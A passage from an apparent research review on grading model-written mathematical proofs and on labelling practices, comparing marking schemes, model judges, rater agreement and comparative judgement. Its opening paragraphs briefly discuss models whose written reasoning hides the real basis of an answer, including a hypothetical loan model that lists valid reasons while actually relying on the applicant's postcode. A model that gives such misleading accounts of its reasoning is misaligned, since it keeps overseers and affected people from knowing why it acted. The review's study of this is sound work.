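More generally, pressure on written reasoning can make it less informative about what the model does.

A developer who wants faithful steps can instead reward the answer's dependence on the reasoning. When Yu and colleagues added their dependence measure to the reward, dependence rose and accuracy stayed about the same. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes training that makes information pass through the written reasoning instead of going straight from the prompt to the answer. On arithmetic and code-repair tasks, this training made shortcuts more visible in the written reasoning. Both methods work without step labels, but they don't guarantee sound reasoning, because a model can depend heavily on a false step.

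### When is a sound argument enough?

A sound argument is valuable even if the model reached its conclusion another way. Mathematicians often guess a result from examples and prove it later, and nobody rejects the proof for that reason. If every step of a model's proof is sound and no case is missing, the theorem is proved, even if the model remembered the result or settled on it before writing the first line.

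Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is often more useful for discounting unreliable outputs than for certifying correct ones. This is sensible for a factual answer or a recommendation, where the text may leave out considerations that affected the result, but too cautious for a complete proof, because a reader who can check the proof can certify the theorem without trusting the model.

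Labelling a step as sound doesn't show that the model relied on it to reach its answer. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and lists four reasons, all true and all relevant to the bank's rules. A labeller could correctly mark every step as right even if the model had based its decision on the applicant's postcode. To find out, the bank would have to change only the postcode and see whether the decision changes.

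## Which rubric and labelling practices help?

Marking schemes have the best evidence. In most experiments, a scheme written for the specific problem brings model judges' grades closer to experts' grades. It can also lead several judges to the same wrong grade, so a practice that raises agreement doesn't always raise accuracy. Researchers have seldom tested the other common practices one at a time, and the evidence for many of them comes from problems that arose when they weren't used.

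Most of the tests below use grades for whole proofs and treat expert grades as correct. Their results apply only roughly to step labels. Step labellers make the same decisions about gaps and abandoned attempts, but they don't decide how many points to deduct for an error.

### Grading with and without a marking scheme

A marking scheme lists the parts of a solution that earn or lose points. For a polynomial problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, one scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three later steps. It caps the grade at 5 out of 7 if the final lemma is flawed and gives nothing for merely stating a theorem.

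That scheme comes from ProofBench, the set of 435 model-written proofs that Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues presented in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality. The experts then used the schemes to grade the proofs, but could also give credit for valid methods that a scheme didn't cover. When two experts graded the same proof, their grades were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

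Ma and colleagues gave six model judges different amounts of help. The table shows how far each judge was from the expert grade on average, in points out of seven:

| Judge | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
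| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Most of the improvement came from the scheme. Five of the six judges did better with the scheme alone than with both documents, some only slightly, and only o3 did better with both.

Without the marking scheme and the reference solution, o3 overscored weak proofs, those worth 0 to 2 points, by 1.7 points on average. It gave one Putnam proof 7 points and labelled it essentially correct. When given both, it detected that a central inequality in the proof fails for some values, and gave the proof 1 point.

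Some of the benefit came from giving the judges the same grading schemes as the human experts. With those schemes, o3's average error was 0.96. It rose to 1.16 when Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new schemes, to 1.20 when o3 wrote them, and to 1.33 with only a reference solution. So between half and two-thirds of the improvement over the reference solution alone depended on using the experts' own schemes. Sharing schemes is good for a labelling project that wants everyone to apply one standard, but it makes the judges look better at mathematics than they are. The experts could also consult an AI-generated judgement while grading, which may have moved their grades towards the models'.

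### Rubrics that a model derives for itself

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *REFGRADER*, avoided the shared-scheme problem by having Gemini 2.5 Pro derive a rubric that the human graders had never used. Their method has five steps:

1. Group the known correct solutions to a problem by approach.
2. Find the group closest to the proof under review.
3. Break that group's solution into its main ideas and smaller steps.
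4. Divide seven points among them.
5. Look for errors in the proof and grade it against the rubric.

They tested this on 90 proofs of shortlisted problems for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and on graded proofs from MathArena, a site that tests models on recent competitions. One version of the rubric gave more points to main steps that were harder to think of.

| Help given to the grader | QWK, shortlist | QWK, MathArena | Average error, MathArena | Correlation, MathArena |
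|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.36 | 2.32 | 0.66 |
| Reference solution | 0.55 | 0.42 | 2.27 | 0.71 |
| Reference and derived rubric | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.49 | 0.73 |
| Reference and difficulty-weighted rubric | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.33 | 0.79 |

The first rubric cut the average error on MathArena by a third but barely changed the correlation, so it mostly corrected the level of the grades. Without help, the grader almost never gave less than 3 points, even to proofs that made no progress. The reference solution alone improved the ranking of proofs more than the level of their grades.

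More elaborate rubrics weren't always better. On the shortlist problems, a rubric that combined difficulty weights with credit for intermediate results scored 0.64, below the plain rubric's 0.70.

### Forty-eight proofs with planted errors

The least favourable results for marking schemes come from Trojan-Bench, the 48 olympiad solutions with planted errors. Ospanov and colleagues took correct solutions to six problems and altered chosen parts so that each error should lose particular points under the scheme. Two experts graded every solution independently, with the scheme and a reference solution on screen, and then agreed on a final grade. Their QWK before discussion was 0.76.

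Ospanov and colleagues then tested 14 model judges. With the scheme and the reference solution, none reached a QWK of 0.70. Without them, the best judge reached 0.53. The averages show what the added information changed:

| Average over 14 judges | Without scheme and reference | With both |
|---|---|---|
| QWK with experts | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Error, in points | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| Correlation with experts | 0.39 | 0.50 |
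| Correlation between judges | 0.44 | 0.64 |

The scheme and reference raised the judges' agreement with one another almost twice as much as their agreement with the experts, and left the average error unchanged. A developer who checked only whether the judges agreed with one another would have overestimated the benefit.

Three judges got worse with the scheme, including Kimi-K2.5, which Ospanov and colleagues group with the smaller models. The experts had given one geometry proof 2 points, and Kimi-K2.5 gave it 1.94 on average over 16 attempts without the scheme. It objected that the proof asserted a trapezoid without justification, treated a shape as a rectangle when it wasn't one, and called two lines perpendicular when they were parallel. With the scheme, it gave the proof 7 points in all 16 attempts. One item in the scheme awarded points for proving that a certain point is the centre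 of a circle, and Kimi-K2.5 accepted that the proof had done so, although it had rejected the supporting steps when it graded without the scheme.

Ospanov and colleagues chose this case for its large gap, so it isn't typical, but it shows how item-by-item rubrics can reward matching words. Each item describes part of a correct proof, and a flawed proof that uses the same theorem in the same place closely resembles that description. Judging items separately also hides how an early error undermines later steps. In another case, GPT-5 Mini marked a proof's definition of its graph as wrong but still gave partial credit for two steps that relied on that graph.

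One example from Ospanov and colleagues suggests that this problem also affects larger models, although they say it doesn't. Gemini 3 Pro penalised the faulty definition in a proof that deserved 0 points, but gave full credit for the later steps and awarded an average of 5.25 points over 16 attempts.

Planted errors may be an especially hard test of marking schemes, because a damaged correct solution keeps most of the wording that the scheme describes. On ProofBench's naturally occurring errors, Qwen3.5-27B reached a QWK of 0.80 with a scheme and a reference solution, and 0.49 with neither. On the 48 planted-error solutions, it reached only about 0.3 with both. The two sets also differ in their mix of grades, which affects QWK, so the planted errors may not account for the whole difference.

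### Making a scheme harder to satisfy with words

A scheme can specify how errors affect later items. The cap in the polynomial scheme does this for one lemma, and a scheme for the graph problem could give no points for anything built on a wrong graph. The *Hard2Verify* rule on inherited errors does this for step labels.

Grading instructions can also put valid reasoning ahead of matching the rubric. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) gives a grading prompt for MathArena that ranks the validity of the reasoning first and calls the use of the rubric "advisory". A different but valid method earns the points for the equivalent rubric items, and a proof loses no points merely for omitting a step in the rubric. Gonzalez and colleagues similarly told their experts to give full credit to any complete proof, whatever method it used. These rules matter because automatically written rubrics tend to follow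 the official solution, which was one of the experts' main complaints about early versions of the ProofBench rubrics.

How strictly a judge should follow the marking scheme depends on the model. In ProofBench, o3 had a lower average error when it could apply the scheme flexibly (0.96) than under strict instructions (1.10). Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower average error under strict instructions (1.23) than under flexible ones (1.34).

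A remedy that takes more compute is to have the judge defend every possible grade. In Ospanov and colleagues' MABGrader, a model writes the best defence it can of each grade from 0 to 7, then rates the defences, rating the promising ones more often. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's QWK on the 48 solutions from 0.45 to 0.63 and reduced its average overgrading from 1.38 points to 0.34.

Most of the gain seems to come from writing and rating the defences. With Qwen3.5-27B, rating every defence five times gave a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.56, nearly the same as the adaptive method's 0.57. Ties go to the lower grade, which helps when judges are generous but could make a harsh judge's grades worse.

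All these methods need a good marking scheme. Ospanov and colleagues point out that writing one without a reference solution is still an open problem, so marking schemes are less useful for new research than for olympiads. None of these studies had experts grade the same proofs with and without a scheme, so the expert agreement figures, though respectable, don't show how much of the agreement is due to the schemes.

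### Fewer categories

People agree more often when they have fewer labels to choose from. Ospanov and colleagues cite agreement of about 90% among people who grade competition proofs only as pass or fail, compared with 58% for their own two experts, who used eight grades. Some of that difference arises because people with fewer labels are more likely to agree by chance.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance. Two people sorted the same model outputs into five categories, with a kappa of 0.45 or 0.54 (the paper gives both figures). Kappa rose to 0.68 when the researchers merged the five categories into two. They merged the labels after the sorting was done, so they kept the original five-category labels.

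Merging categories works best when most disagreements are between the same two. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, physics PhD students reviewed answers that an automatic grader had rejected, and decided whether the benchmark, the grader or the model that wrote the answer was at fault. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 140 of 196 questions, or 71%. In 34 of the 56 disagreements, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the grader. Merging those two categories would raise agreement to 89%, but the merged label would no longer show whether the question itself needed fixing.

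The reviewers already had a rule that a benchmark error takes precedence when the question or its reference solution is defective, but 53 of the 56 disagreements still involved that category. Reviewers could use the rule to choose a label once they had found a defect, but not to decide whether there was one.

**Two categories can be too few.** Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and tested how well different judges picked the best one. The proofs picked by a judge that could say only "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48 points. Another judge graded from 0 to 7, using the marking scheme and the reference solution, and read each proof five times. Its picks averaged 4.14, and perfect selection would have given 4.62. The second judge had other advantages besides its scale, but a pass-or-fail judge can't choose between two proofs that it passes.

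For step labels, a sensible compromise is to ask only whether the step is sound, and to record anything else separately.

### Rules for gaps and exploration

Merging categories can't resolve a disagreement about what counts as an error. In *PhysElite* (2026), which uses olympiad-level physics problems, a model judge and a human grader both accepted one solution's final answer but differed over how much explanation an entropy calculation needed. A written rule on how to treat gaps in explanation would have given them both the same standard to apply.

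Graders also need a rule for abandoned attempts, because model-written proofs sometimes start with a wrong approach and then restart with a valid one. The experts in ProofBench graded the final argument, but Ma and colleagues' judge often counted the early mistakes as well and gave some correct proofs almost no credit. The right rule depends on the label's purpose, since a first-error label may be meant to catch the early mistake.

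Yeadon and colleagues didn't repeat their pilot after adding a rule for exploration, so the rule's effect is unknown. Beesetty's experiment is better evidence that wording matters, because a model agreed with people far more often once it had their exact instructions.

### Separate fields, and fields to drop

A single grade combines whether there is an error with how serious it is. Recording these in separate fields shows when two graders find the same error but disagree about its severity, as an expert and ProofAutoGrader did with the false geometry lemma. A PRM that needs only right-or-wrong labels can use the first field alone.

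However, splitting the questions doesn't reliably make the final grade more accurate. Ma and colleagues tested judges that first decided whether a proof was correct and listed its errors, then graded it in a second pass. The average error fell from 1.37 to 1.25 for o4-mini but rose from 0.96 to 1.07 for o3. Separate fields are more useful for showing where graders disagree.

Each extra field takes time to label, so a project should drop fields that provide no information, as Yeadon and colleagues did with coherence and error type after their pilot.

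### Pilots, worked examples and check questions

Pilot grading helps a project find cases its rules don't cover. Before the main grading of ProofBench, two experts independently graded 108 proofs, discussed their disagreements and revised the grading rules. The pilot plausibly helped, but its effect is unmeasured because Ma and colleagues don't report agreement before and after the discussion.

Worked examples have some support from education research. Jonsson and Svingby reviewed 75 studies of scoring rubrics in 2007 and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are specific to the topic, score several criteria separately, and come with examples or training for the graders. They also concluded that a rubric doesn't make judgements valid by itself. Similarly, schemes and reference solutions in Trojan-Bench made model judges more consistent with one another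 but didn't reduce their average error.

**Check questions.** Items with known answers, like those OpenAI mixed into the labelling work for PRM800K, can catch careless labellers, but they give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a labeller is right 75% of the time, a score based on 20 check questions has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

The known answers to check questions also have to be right. Ospanov and colleagues audited 50 proofs in which a model had planted errors meant to lower the grade by a set number of points, and the experts' grades exactly matched the intended grades only 67% of the time. Check questions are therefore safer when labellers have to locate a clear error than when they have to decide how many points to deduct for it.

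### How much do extra raters help?

Averaging several raters' scores removes some of their random error. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much. If one rater's scores have reliability r, the average of k raters' scores has reliability

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For r = 0.5 and three raters, this gives 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Further raters help less and less:

| Raters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
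| Reliability of the average | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

The formula assumes that the raters are equally reliable and that their errors are unrelated. It applies to scores, such as grades or estimated probabilities, but not to first-error labels. If one rater marks step 2 and another marks step 7, their average of 4.5 is meaningless, so the project needs a majority vote or an adjudicator.

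Averaging doesn't remove a shared bias. If three graders each give a proof 2 points too many, their average is also 2 points too high. Ospanov and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro grade each of the 48 solutions 16 times and took the most common grade, but QWK was 0.45 with either one attempt or 16. In one proof, an index was off by one. The experts treated this as an algebraic error and gave the proof 5. One of the model's outputs mentioned the error but called it a typo, and all 16 gave the proof 7.

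Repeated readings help more when a judge is erratic. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* applies Mahdavi and colleagues' method to 90 proofs with human grades. A single reading by Nemotron, a small model, had a correlation of 0.56 with the human grades, and the average of five readings had a correlation of 0.73. If the readings are interchangeable, this rise implies that any two of them have a correlation of about 0.5, and that the correlation with the human grades would level off near 0.8 however many readings were averaged. Adding one reading from each of two Gemini models, for a total of seven readings per proof, raised the correlation above 0.8.

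Agreement between models can't replace a comparison with people, because even different models can share tendencies that people don't. In an astronomy pilot reported in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two human annotators labelled 90 items, and their kappa was only 0.17. Two leading models from different companies reached 0.60 on the same items. Every pair of models agreed more closely than any model did with a person. However, the task is very different from checking proofs, and one of the two annotators wasn't an expert.

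### Keeping raters independent

Extra raters add less information if they have all seen the same suggestion. The ProofBench experts worked together in meeting rooms and could open an AI-generated judgement, and the physics reviewers saw an AI-generated preliminary review. These aids save time and may prevent oversights, but they can make measured agreement higher than it would be between people working alone.

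The reference answer can have the same effect, as the experiments with certified answers showed. A project can have raters label each solution before they see the answer, then show them the answer and let them revise, keeping both labels. Yeadon and colleagues tested this order on model judges and compared it with simply asking the judges to reconsider. Revealing the answer raised the rate at which judges withdrew their flags by 41 percentage points on error-free solutions, but also by 19 points on solutions with a right answer and a faulty step, where withdrawing was wrong. With both labels on record, a project can send the withdrawn flags to an expert.

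When raters disagree, hiding who proposed each label, as Yeadon and colleagues did, keeps an adjudicator from favouring people over models or a senior colleague over a junior one, but it can't correct a mistake that the adjudicator shares with one side. Ma and colleagues instead had two experts discuss any grades that differed by more than a point. The experts had to agree on whether the proof was incorrect, partly successful, nearly complete or correct before settling the exact grade.

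Projects should also publish each rater's original labels. If a dataset contains only the final labels, readers can't see which items were disputed or recalculate agreement after merging categories or restoring discarded items. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* released the labels of all seven of its human and model raters. Its professional annotators worked for a fixed fee, with a published promise that nobody would change their labels to improve agreement with a model.

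### Comparing instead of grading

Comparative judgement does without a rubric. Judges see two pieces of work at a time and choose the better one, and a statistical model turns their choices into a score for each piece. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which

chance that A beats B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A's score is 1 point higher than B's, A should win about 73% of the time.

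Davies and colleagues used this method to study what mathematicians mean by proof. They collected 175 explanations of at most 40 words from students and mathematicians, and 29 mathematicians made 1,941 comparisons between them. To measure reliability, the researchers repeatedly split the judges into two random groups and correlated the groups' scores, which typically gave 0.68. Since each group had half the judges, the Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 gives a reliability of about 0.81 for the full set of judges. Ten people who hadn't studied mathematics beyond the age of 16 judged the same explanations, and their split-half correlation was 0.39.

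So experts can judge mathematical writing fairly consistently without written criteria. But the explanations they compared were short, and half of the experts' comparisons took less than 11 seconds. Comparing two olympiad proofs would take far longer. The scores are also relative, so the best of 20 proofs could still be wrong, and a comparison doesn't show which step contains the error.

Ma and colleagues had o3 compare proofs in pairs. Comparing all 16 proofs of a problem with one another takes 120 comparisons, while grading each proof five times takes 80 readings. Grades from a judge with a grading scheme and a reference solution still picked better proofs than the comparisons did. Comparative judgement is therefore better suited to qualities that are hard to define, such as clarity, than to finding the first wrong step.

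### Practices, evidence and costs

| Practice | Evidence | Known costs |
|---|---|---|
| Marking scheme for each problem | Raised accuracy in Ma and colleagues and Mahdavi and colleagues; raised agreement more than accuracy in Ospanov and colleagues | Needs a reference solution; can reward matching words |
| Defending every possible grade | Raised accuracy for all four judges tested by Ospanov and colleagues | Many more model calls; favours low grades in a tie |
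| Fewer categories | Raises agreement | Loses detail needed for ranking or repair |
| Written rules for gaps and exploration | Shared instructions raised agreement in one experiment; no direct test on proofs | A rule that suits one use may not suit another |
| Pilots, examples and check questions | Education research supports examples and training; little before-and-after evidence for step labels | Expert time; check answers can be wrong |
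| Several independent raters | Reduces random error | Cost grows with each rater; shared bias remains |
| Labelling before seeing the answer | Kept a record of correct flags that model judges later withdrew; untested on people | A second pass over each solution |
| Comparative judgement | Reliable among experts for short explanations | Doesn't locate errors or show that a proof is valid |
| Publishing raw labels | Lets others recalculate agreement; no effect on the labels themselves | Extra work to prepare the data |
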